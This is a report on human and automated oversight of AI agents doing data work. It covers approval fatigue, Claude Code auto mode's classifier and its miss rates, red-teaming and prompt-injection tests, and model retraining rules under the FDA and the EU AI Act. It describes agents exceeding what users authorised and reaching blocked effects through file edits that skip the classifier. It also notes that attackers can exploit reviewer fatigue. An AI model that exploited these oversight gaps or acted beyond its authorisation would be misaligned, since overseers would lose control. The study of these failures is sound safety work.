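The experiment's screens focused on whether an action broke the user's limits. A deletion screen also needs to show whether the deletion can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends making this clearer. Whether a deletion can be undone depends on the database and how the bank has set it up. In the tests by Kaya and colleagues, Cassandra's default snapshots recovered every protected row that agents deleted, while 15 percent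 of trials on SQLite ended in permanent loss. A message such as "Recoverable until 19 December" would give the analyst much more information than a general warning about deletion.

The buttons matter too. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. If the analyst rejects only dropping the table, the agent might propose emptying it instead, which would do the same damage. A "keep this table and its contents" button would rule out both. The screen could also offer a safer alternative, such as renaming the table and deleting it a month later if nothing has broken. The rename might still interrupt tonight's scoring, but the bank could reverse it in seconds.

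All this makes the prompt longer, but the shortest prompt in the experiment was also the least safe. To follow IMDA's advice to keep requests short, a prompt can put the supporting evidence one click away, but the analyst still needs to see the consequence at the top.

### How far the results apply

In both experiments, people made decisions about simulated tasks and had nothing to lose. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were unpaid, and Yan paid each participant $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. A person whose own savings or job was at stake might read more carefully. But they would have other work to do, and prompts that arrive for weeks may get less attention than a dozen in one sitting.

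Yan excluded people who worked in the software industry, and Hossain et al. recruited through social media. Data professionals are probably better at understanding what a command does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people with at least basic Python skills on code from an AI agent. Advanced programmers successfully handled 57 percent of the silent errors, compared with 17 percent for beginners, but there were only seven people in the advanced group and six in the beginner group.

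Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they left a silent error in place, so confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed one. They were checking finished code rather than approving actions, but an analyst who feels sure about a table may also be mistaken.

Knowing how to review carefully also doesn't guarantee that people will do it at a prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures are self-reported.

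Developers in the survey who inspected diffs, which show what changed between two versions of a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review commands closely. Still, a data platform could easily provide an equivalent, such as the number of rows before and after a change and a list of everything that reads the table.

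Neither experiment included a data science action such as dropping a table, overwriting a feature or replacing a model. The closest was permanently deleting the old timesheet, which 12 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed. Far fewer people would know that a live model depends on a table labelled "temporary" than know what a timesheet is, so a bare prompt could plausibly do even worse in data work, and a statement of consequences could help more, but nobody has tested this.

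A bank could test this on its own staff. Under IMDA's framework, organisations should audit human oversight regularly, and the unsafe approval rate is a good measure for this. The bank could plant a few requests like the dropped table among ordinary ones and count how many its analysts approve. It could connect the planted requests to a copy of the database so that a wrong approval does no damage. It should also include some requests with an incomplete summary, to check whether analysts still open the evidence.

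## Frequent prompts, approval fatigue and automated review

The volunteers in those experiments faced at most 18 prompts each. A developer supervising a coding agent can face dozens or hundreds in a day, which makes approval fatigue much more likely. Most of the evidence concerns Claude Code, which some people use for data work, but Anthropic's figures don't separate that from ordinary programming.

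### What a 93 percent approval rate means

Users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent. Anthropic gives no sample size for either figure, and no outsider appears to have checked them. Salerno and colleagues repeat the 93 percent figure but did not measure it.

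A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests would do harm. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 980, or 98 percent. Reviewers who approve 930 could be doing very different jobs:

| Reviewers | Harmful requests refused (of 20) | Harmless requests refused (of 980) | Unsafe approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
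| Careful but overcautious | 20 | 50 | 0% |
| Half attentive | 10 | 60 | 50% |
| Refusing at random | 1 | 69 | 95% |

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. People do push back when they have something substantial to read. But a plan is a draft, and rejecting it is the normal way to ask for changes, so closer attention may explain only part of the gap.

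Users' settings are more worrying. Anthropic found that 62 percent had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many had also written rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. A data science agent does most of its work in Python, so such a rule would remove nearly every confirmation.

### Planting a dangerous command

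Anthropic also tested attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would do no damage if approved. It then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated reviewer. The four counts below are calculated from the published totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
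|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands and auto mode caught 89 percent. Also asking a person would have stopped only six more than auto mode alone.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused only about 5 percent. The drop looks like fatigue, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start. Fatigue can't be the main problem, since testers failed to refuse about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

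The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so the 13.6 percent may underestimate the rate for a bank analyst working on live data. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers given the barest prompt refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, although half of all requests in that study were unsafe. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result and does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this test.

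### What auto mode allows and blocks

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). According to Claude Code's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode by default on every plan. Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that have applied the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

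Suppose an analyst uses Claude Code for the churn project. In auto mode, each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies any rules the analyst or the bank has written, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one covering all Python commands.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder mostly go ahead without review.
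3. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. This includes shell commands, such as one that runs a Python script.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer route or asks the analyst. The analyst can also open a list of blocked actions and approve one for another try.
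5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the analyst.

Step 5 can't work in an unattended run. Anthropic's March design ended the run at that point, but according to the current documentation, the agent continues without the blocked action. An overnight churn job could therefore spend hours on workarounds, so the morning report should list every block.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive command output either, because a file or web page could contain planted instructions. This is sensible for security but a drawback in data work. If a query shows that the live churn model reads tmp_spend_bands every night, the classifier won't receive that result. The default rules would probably still block the deletion if the analyst had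 not named the table, but if the analyst had named it, the classifier might treat the deletion as authorised. The bank could reduce this risk by using a feature that attaches trusted notes to a command's results, such as a list of the tables that live models use.

### Published error rates

The classifier works in two stages. A quick check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the case more carefully before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March:

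| Test | Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more of the harmful actions through. The 17 percent miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

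In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change did not give the agent permission to overwrite the shared history. A request to "tidy up the churn tables" could lead to the same mistake.

### Later results and outside tests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on DevOps tasks (deploying and running software) that had a clear goal but an unclear target, extent or level of risk. The tasks led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless actions that reached the classifier.

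These tasks were deliberately hard, and Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's. The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of case:

| Harmful actions tested | Share allowed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, counting only actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% |
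| Ambiguous tasks, counting all actions | 81.0% |

The last two rows differ because 36.8 percent of the state-changing actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. When a command-line tool wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Anthropic lets these edits through because version control makes them easy to review and undo. That reasoning is weaker in data science, where teams often keep large data files out of version control. If the only copy of the bank's cleaned customer data is in the project folder, the agent could overwrite it without review.

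The test dates from April, and Anthropic has improved auto mode since then. Ambiguity remains a problem for this kind of review. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (November 2026) found that the automated reviewers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved 54 to 93 percent of out-of-scope actions when they had only the user's original request. Spelling out what the agent may do helps. For example, "Delete the tables you created today in the scratch folder, and nothing else" sets much clearer limits than "free up some space".

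The 7 percent in the table comes from a two-week project with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo attacked auto mode, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tried again with attacks Anthropic had not seen. On these attacks, the strengthened auto mode caught about half of what the earlier version had missed. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the project as a pilot for building up Apollo's methods.

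In another outside test, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it read. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, wants to see more independent confirmation.

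Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is encouraging for auto mode, but users chose their own mode. People doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is.

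*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a system that runs a command and records its effects, then has a language model review them and decide whether to keep them. This would suit data science well, because a script's code may look harmless even when running it removes 40,000 customer rows. It wouldn't help with an email, which can't be unsent.

### What developers say and do

In two surveys from late 2026, Salerno et al. and Wu et al. also asked people about their habits. Neither sample was random, and people may not report their habits accurately.

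Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues' interviews suggest several reasons:

- **Familiarity.** One person worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.
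- **Volume.** The same person said there was "no way" to go through them all.
- **Time pressure.** Another person often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

Some people also checked requests less carefully because the agent was working in an isolated environment, which is often reasonable. But about three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

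Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. If an analyst clicks "allow" on 50 scripts just to finish sooner, software that learns from those clicks might start approving scripts automatically.

Wu and colleagues found that 64 percent of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both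 hear about more problems and approve more prompts without close review.

Of 203 developers surveyed, only 41 (20 percent) said they logged or audited what their agents did, while 63 percent required approval or a warning before risky actions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9 percent wanted lasting records or audit logs. Some employers may keep logs that their developers don't know about, but many teams probably rely on a person's approval at the time and would have little to examine if it turned out to be a mistake. If data teams work the same way, a bank could have an approval step for its customer churn agent and still be unable to tell who approved what.

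### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that sending more actions to a person can make an agent less safe. Attention is limited, so a reviewer who has spent it on harmless requests may have little left for the dangerous one. Turan models the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous request correctly as:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and *C* is their capacity. Up to *C* requests, the reviewer never makes a mistake. After that, each request lowers the chance of a correct decision by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 percent.

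Suppose the churn agent makes 100 requests in a day, five of them harmful, and the analyst has a capacity of 25. If the analyst reviews everything, the model gives these chances of stopping each harmful request:

| Place in the queue | 10th | 30th | 50th | 70th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping it | 100% | 90% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

On average, the analyst stops 2.8 of the five harmful requests, and 2.2 get through. Suppose software instead approves 70 requests automatically and sends the analyst only 30, including four of the harmful ones, all among the first 25. The analyst stops those four, and only the one the software approved gets through. But if the software had wrongly approved three harmful requests, having the analyst review everything would have been safer.

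It is very optimistic to assume that a fresh reviewer catches every harmful request. If fresh reviewers caught only 17 percent, as in Anthropic's test, and their catch rate fell at the same relative rate as they tired, about 4.5 of the five harmful requests would get through with full review and 4.3 with the filter. Cutting the number of prompts would hardly matter, so the software would have to block dangerous actions itself, or the prompts would have to become much easier to judge.

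Turan's own simulation used 125 actions by coding agents. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64 percent of them to the reviewer and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending everything let 57 percent through. These numbers depend on a mixture of data and assumptions:

| Part of the simulation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Risk score for each action | Measured, using a language model |
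| Which actions are dangerous | One person's judgement, Turan's |
| How much reviewers disagree | Measured, but among three reviewers played by a language model |
| Capacity, speed of decline and the 20 percent floor | Assumed |
| Perfect judgement when fresh | Assumed |

Two thirds of the test actions counted as dangerous, so the 64 percent figure doesn't show how often a real agent should ask. Turan says that the finding is the shape of the curve, and that even the shape follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Anthropic's drop from 17 to 5 percent supports some decline, but nobody has measured the curve for people reviewing agents. The model also leaves out rest, though an analyst who handles 25 requests before lunch and 25 after may do better than one who handles 50 in a row.

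Attackers could also exploit approval fatigue. In the simulation, when a policy sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, a malicious request got through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless ones. When a policy sent only 26 percent, it took about 100 harmless requests to reach the same rate.

### How often to check progress

Besides answering prompts about single actions, people also need to check that a long task is on course. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of these checks as a problem of saving time. They call the checks confirmations, but the checks work like checkpoints.

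They first watched eight people supervise agents and saw a common pattern. People confirmed whether the result looked right, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. The model estimates the time each part would take, weighted by the chance that the first error occurs at each step:

P(first error at step m) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ₋₁ × (1 − pₘ)

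Here *p* is the chance that the agent gets a step right, assuming the earlier ones were right. An agent that is 90 percent reliable at each step has a 35 percent chance of completing ten steps without an error. The model calculates backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the total expected time.

In a simplified example, an agent building a churn model cleans the data wrongly one time in five, and building the model takes 30 minutes. Checking the cleaned data first saves an average of six minutes of wasted modelling, so the check is worth doing if it takes the analyst less than about six minutes. Finding the mistake sooner would save some more time.

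Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that were shopping online, editing images or playing a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The benefit depended on where the error was:

| Position of the error | Change in completion time |
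|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Every run in this comparison contained an error. At the reliability the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and extra checks would only add time to those runs. The saving in ordinary use would therefore probably be smaller, and it should shrink further as agents improve.

The result supports checking a data analysis early, because an early mistake, such as a wrong definition of churn, can spoil everything that follows. However, the model counts only time and assumes that people recognise an error when they see it. A well-timed check doesn't help if the analyst fails to notice a doubled revenue total. The researchers suggest adding other factors, such as money and risk, and considering mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. Without these changes,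 the schedule might skip a check before a reliable agent deletes the customer table.

### Where people should spend their attention

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people should keep overseeing agents but that the job needs redesigning. They say that long use of automation weakens the skills oversight requires, so reviewers become less able to step in when they are needed. They recommend deliberate pauses at important points, displays that help people understand the situation again, training to recognise fatigue, and rotating reviewers. These ideas draw on decades of research into automation, but the case for them would be much stronger with evidence that reviewers catch more planted errors after several weeks of real work. Hossain and colleagues' better screens reduced unsafe approvals, but people found them more tiring, and the experiment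 lasted only one session.

Anthropic's alternative is to let a model screen routine actions. For clearly dangerous commands, the evidence for this is now better than for ordinary approval prompts. To justify it for a churn agent, a bank would need a low miss rate on its own kind of work, including vague requests and changes that skip the classifier. Replacing careful reviewers is also harder to justify than replacing people who approve everything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

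A bank could also require human approval only for actions that nobody can undo, as Zhong and colleagues' advice on reversibility implies. In Wu and colleagues' survey, two thirds of developers wanted a similar check before the agent changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. In Claude Code, the bank could write rules that require a prompt for particular commands even in auto mode. But these rules match the command as written, so they could miss a deletion inside a Python script. The bank would have to show that its software recognises irreversible actions however they are issued, perhaps by checking for them at the database.

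It would also have to show that people pay attention when prompts are rare. Turan's model predicts they will, because they have more attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite, since people who seldom need to intervene lose touch with the work. Rules written in advance were not an easy solution in Yan's experiment, where people approved most of the overreach they were shown. Li and colleagues' system saved effort by asking experts about features only when the answer could change the outcome, but those experts were answering questions throughout the task. An analyst who sees one deletion request a month, by contrast, may need to see the table's recent history before they can judge the request.

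## Approval before a model is retrained

A bank that retrains its churn model every three months has only four new versions a year to approve, so approval fatigue is unlikely to be the main problem. The approver will have more trouble judging whether the new model is better, because a worse one still runs without visible errors.

Retraining means fitting a model again on newer data. It deletes nothing, and the bank can keep the old version. But once the new model is in use, it changes who receives an offer or, in other settings, who gets a loan or which patient a doctor sees first.

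### How a retrained model can get worse

The new data may contain errors. Suppose that after a software update in October, a bank's system starts recording closed accounts as "dormant". A model retrained on the autumn data would predict that almost no customers leave. If the bank also took its test data from those months, the test would not reveal the mistake.

The data may also reflect the old model's effects. Say 1,000 customers have falling balances, and 400 of them would leave if the bank did nothing. The old model flags the whole group, the bank sends offers, and only 200 leave. A model retrained on these results would put the group's risk at 20 percent instead of 40. If the bank sends offers only to customers whose risk is above 30 percent, a similar group would get no offers next time, and 400 would leave.

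A bank can reduce this problem by withholding offers from a small random sample of customers and using that sample to estimate the risk that customers leave without an offer. If the bank withheld offers from 50 of these customers, it would lose about ten it could have kept, and the estimate would still be rough.

Finally, a better average can hide harm to a small group. In the invented example below, the bank tests both models on 10,000 customers, 2,000 of whom left. Of these customers, 500 bank only in a branch, and 100 of those 500 left. Recall is the share of leavers that a model correctly flags.

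| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All customers classified correctly | 8,400 of 10,000 (84.0%) | 8,649 of 10,000 (86.5%) |
| Recall, all customers | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,265 of 2,000 (63%) |
| Recall, branch-only customers | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Branch-only customers classified correctly | 420 of 500 (84.0%) | 422 of 500 (84.4%) |

The new model misses 70 of the 100 branch-only leavers, yet overall recall rises. Overall recall is an average of each group's recall, weighted by its share of the leavers:

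overall recall = 0.95 × 65% + 0.05 × 30% = 63%

Branch-only customers make up 5 percent of the leavers, so halving the model's recall for them lowers overall recall by only 1.5 points. A five-point gain among all other leavers more than offsets that loss.

Accuracy rises slightly even within the small group. The new model flags far fewer branch-only customers, which cuts false alarms from 40 to 8 but raises missed leavers from 40 to 70. An approver therefore needs to see recall for each group and the number of customers it is based on. If the test included only ten branch-only leavers, a fall from six caught to three could easily be chance.

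### A controlled release

A careful bank could let the agent do most of the work and still control what goes live:

1. **Trigger.** The agent proposes retraining because the data have drifted, enough new data have arrived or the scheduled date has come.
2. **Data check.** Software compares the new data with earlier months and looks for missing records, changed definitions and sudden jumps, such as a collapse in closed accounts.
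3. **Candidate model.** The agent trains a new model on a copy of the data while the old one stays in use.
4. **Comparison on fixed tests.** Both models score the same customers, whose records the agent can't open. One test set stays the same so that results are comparable over time, and another contains recent customers.
5. **Human approval.** A named person sees the results for each group and any warnings, then approves or rejects the release.
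6. **Limited release.** The new model scores perhaps 5 percent of customers at first.
7. **Rollback.** If results cross a limit that the bank set beforehand, the software restores the old model.

The agent should ask for confirmation at step 5. Training a candidate on a copy uses computing time but doesn't affect customers, so asking before step 3 would interrupt someone who has no results to judge. If one command both retrains the model and puts it into use, the bank should split it in two.

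A limited release catches crashes and absurd scores well, but it often misses harm to small groups. Suppose the bank has 200,000 customers, in the same proportions as in the example, and 20 percent leave over a year. A 5 percent release would include about 500 branch-only customers, and only about eight of them would leave in a month. The bank would need many months to notice a fall in the model's recall for this group, so it has to rely on the fixed tests to detect one.

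Rolling back a bad model can't recall offers that the bank has already sent or remove the model's effects from the next round of training data.

### Rules that sort new models

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates much of this process for medical models. The software retrains a model with each batch of data, tests it on a fixed set of patients and issues one of four decisions: approve, approve conditionally, send to clinical review, or reject. It also raises a separate alarm if the model already in use appears unsafe.

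The researchers tested the software on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The first rounds used ordinary data from one hospital, and the software approved every model. The researchers designed later rounds to provoke particular decisions.

| Round | What the researchers did | Sensitivity of the new model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trained the first model | 0.723 | Approve |
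| 6 | Added patients from another hospital | 0.809 | Approve conditionally |
| 7 | Mixed another hospital's data into the training set | 0.702 | Clinical review |
| 8 | Added 100 patients with extreme distortions in their data | 0.697 | Approve, with an alarm about the model in use |
| 10 | Added 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | Reject, with an alarm about the model in use |

In round 7, sensitivity was still above 0.66, the absolute minimum for avoiding review. The software sent the model to review anyway because sensitivity had fallen 0.021 below the first model's, more than the permitted 0.015. This rule is useful because a decline can matter before sensitivity reaches the minimum.

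The approval in round 8 is harder to understand. Afdideh and colleagues describe its sensitivity of 0.697 as above all thresholds, but a permitted fall of 0.015 from 0.723 implies a limit of 0.708. Another setting may have suspended the comparison. A person comparing rounds 7 and 8 would have good reason to question the approval.

The round 10 model missed more than half of the sepsis cases, but its AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.922 for the first model. An approver who saw only AUROC, the main measure in Li and colleagues' feature experiments, would have noticed little wrong.

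Rollback couldn't fix the problem in the final round, because the new model was unsafe and the old one was failing on the same data. A bank in that position could pause the offers or fall back on a simple rule until someone finds the cause.

The software's drift detector could trigger retraining. In a separate test with real data from two hospitals, it caught every shift in batches of at least 500 patients and raised no false alarms at the chosen threshold. It was less reliable with small batches. It detects only changes in the inputs. For example, if a rival bank launches a better account, customers may start leaving even though their input data looks the same as before, and the detector would miss the change.

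The designed rounds mainly confirm that the rules work as written. The underlying models are conventional, not language-model agents, and the results do not include clinicians' decisions on the cases sent for review.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical AI has a well-developed alternative to approving each new model. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, can instead approve future changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make the changes it lists without a new application.

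The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which recommends the same three parts as the 2024 version. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law. The table summarises the detailed 2024 text and applies each part to the churn model.

| Part of the plan | What FDA recommends | What a bank might write |
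|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether software or people will put them into effect | Retrain every quarter on the latest two years of data, with the same features and the same definition of churn |
| Modification protocol | The methods for handling data, retraining, testing and updating, with pass marks set in advance | Release only if recall stays within two points of the original model's, overall and in each listed group |
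| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the protocol controls them | Newer data may track customers better but may also reflect past offers, so keep a random sample without offers |

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing only with the most recent version would let small losses add up. If each quarterly update could pass with recall two points lower than the previous version's, a model that started at 60 percent could fall to 44 percent in two years without failing a test.

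The guidance also recommends keeping test data away from the people developing the model and asks what will prevent bias if they use the same test repeatedly. This matters even more with an agent, which can retrain cheaply until something passes. If a candidate that is no better has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent candidates passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

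A bank should limit the number of attempts and show the approver all of them. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer record a failure it can't resolve and leave the change out. The FDA allows another test if an investigation finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

One of FDA's hypothetical scenarios shows the limits of an approved retraining plan. The plan lets a manufacturer retrain a hospital monitor to raise fewer false alarms without losing too much sensitivity. The retrained model can also predict when a patient will become unstable, which the original couldn't do. The manufacturer needs a new application before it can advertise that ability, because the plan contains no method for testing it.

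The other scenario concerns software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the intended retraining, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard, the measure of what counts as a correct answer, so it needs a new application. A bank that changes its definition of a lost customer should likewise expect a full review, even if the retrained model scores well.

### Advance approval and individual confirmation

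Someone who confirms a single release can examine the finished model and may notice a problem nobody predicted. But they may also be under pressure to accept it, especially if a team has spent weeks on the update. With an advance plan, the reviewer sets the pass mark before anyone has a result to defend, but has to think of the important tests beforehand. A plan that checks recall by age and sex could miss a problem among branch-only customers.

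A change control plan is much narrower than the "Always allow" setting in Genie Code, because it permits only listed changes that pass their tests. It is closer to the rules people wrote in advance in Yan's experiment, but it requires evidence each time.

The plan saves the manufacturer from submitting another application to the regulator, but people can still take part in the release. FDA asks the manufacturer to state whether software will apply the updates automatically or a person will be involved, and suggests limits on the range of automatic updates. Separate quality rules require manufacturers to review and approve design changes and record the approvals.

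Combining the two approaches makes sense for a bank. Software could reject candidate models that fail the agreed tests, and a person could confirm those that pass. Changes outside the plan would go to a larger review. After a year of releases without problems, the bank might let routine updates go ahead automatically, provided it kept checking the results for each group.

### An authorised device

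Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air they can breathe out). The manufacturer developed version 2 under a change control plan.

An FDA record lists "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" as cleared on 7 November 2025, with its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) authorised. But Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, link the plan to the device's original authorisation in 2024. Some of them work for the manufacturer, Imvaria.

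They ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF cases found | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other lung diseases correctly identified as not IPF | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The two versions gave different results for ten patients. The totals imply that version 2 was correct for eight of them and version 1 for two, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

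The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets and show that it was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1, but not to prove an improvement. Version 2 passed easily, with a 95 percent interval for the change in sensitivity that ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. Still, ten points is a generous margin for a device that finds 41 percent of cases, since a loss that large would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it now catches.

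A new version of a model can pass a "not worse" test and still have the old version's weaknesses. Among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75 percent of the expected level, both versions found only 11.8 percent of IPF cases. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues warn that their subgroups are too small for firm claims about any one of them.

Using the same patients made the comparison efficient, but the scans are getting old. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* notes that they date from 2005 to 2018 and that the results may not apply to newer equipment. Partly for this reason, FDA requires further data collection after release. A test set for a customer churn model would have the same weakness if its data came from before mobile banking.

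Fibresolve is a good example of a bounded change but not of continual retraining, because the manufacturer trained the new component on the same group of patients as version 1, with extra information about many of them. The study compares only two versions of the device, so its results don't show whether the plan made the release safer than a separate FDA review would have.

### What the EU AI Act requires

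The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most of these duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

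Whether a data science project is high-risk depends on what the organisation uses it for:

| Use of the model | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Choosing which bank customers get a retention offer | Not high-risk |
| Assessing whether a person should get a loan | High-risk from December 2027 |
| Detecting financial fraud | Not high-risk, because the credit category excludes it |
| Ranking job applicants or marking exams | High-risk from December 2027 |
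| Predicting which employees will leave, to decide on promotions | High-risk from December 2027 |
| Diagnosing disease, in a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk from August 2028 |

The churn project therefore probably falls outside these duties. That could change if the bank started using churn scores to decide who can borrow, even if the model stayed the same.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too readily, override their outputs and stop them. These duties concern oversight while the system is in use. They do not specifically require a person to approve every retraining, although an approval step could help a provider show that its oversight works.

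Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. For a loan model, the logs should at least show which version scored an applicant. A bank would be wise to keep the approval record with these logs, since a log of the model's decisions doesn't include the reasons for releasing it.

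Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act is the rule closest to FDA's plans. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. Systems that keep learning after release don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this documentation must be. Afdideh and colleagues add that the EU has no equivalent of FDA's procedure for approving such plans.

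FDA and the AI Act also differ on who checks the plan. FDA reviews a medical manufacturer's plan before authorising it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a loan-scoring model generally carries out its own conformity assessment, so a bank that builds one could be judging its own list of permitted changes. An outside reviewer would make that list more credible.

Article 15 also addresses offers that distort the next round of data. It requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into future inputs. A vague promise to "retrain regularly" would be a poor way to meet that duty.

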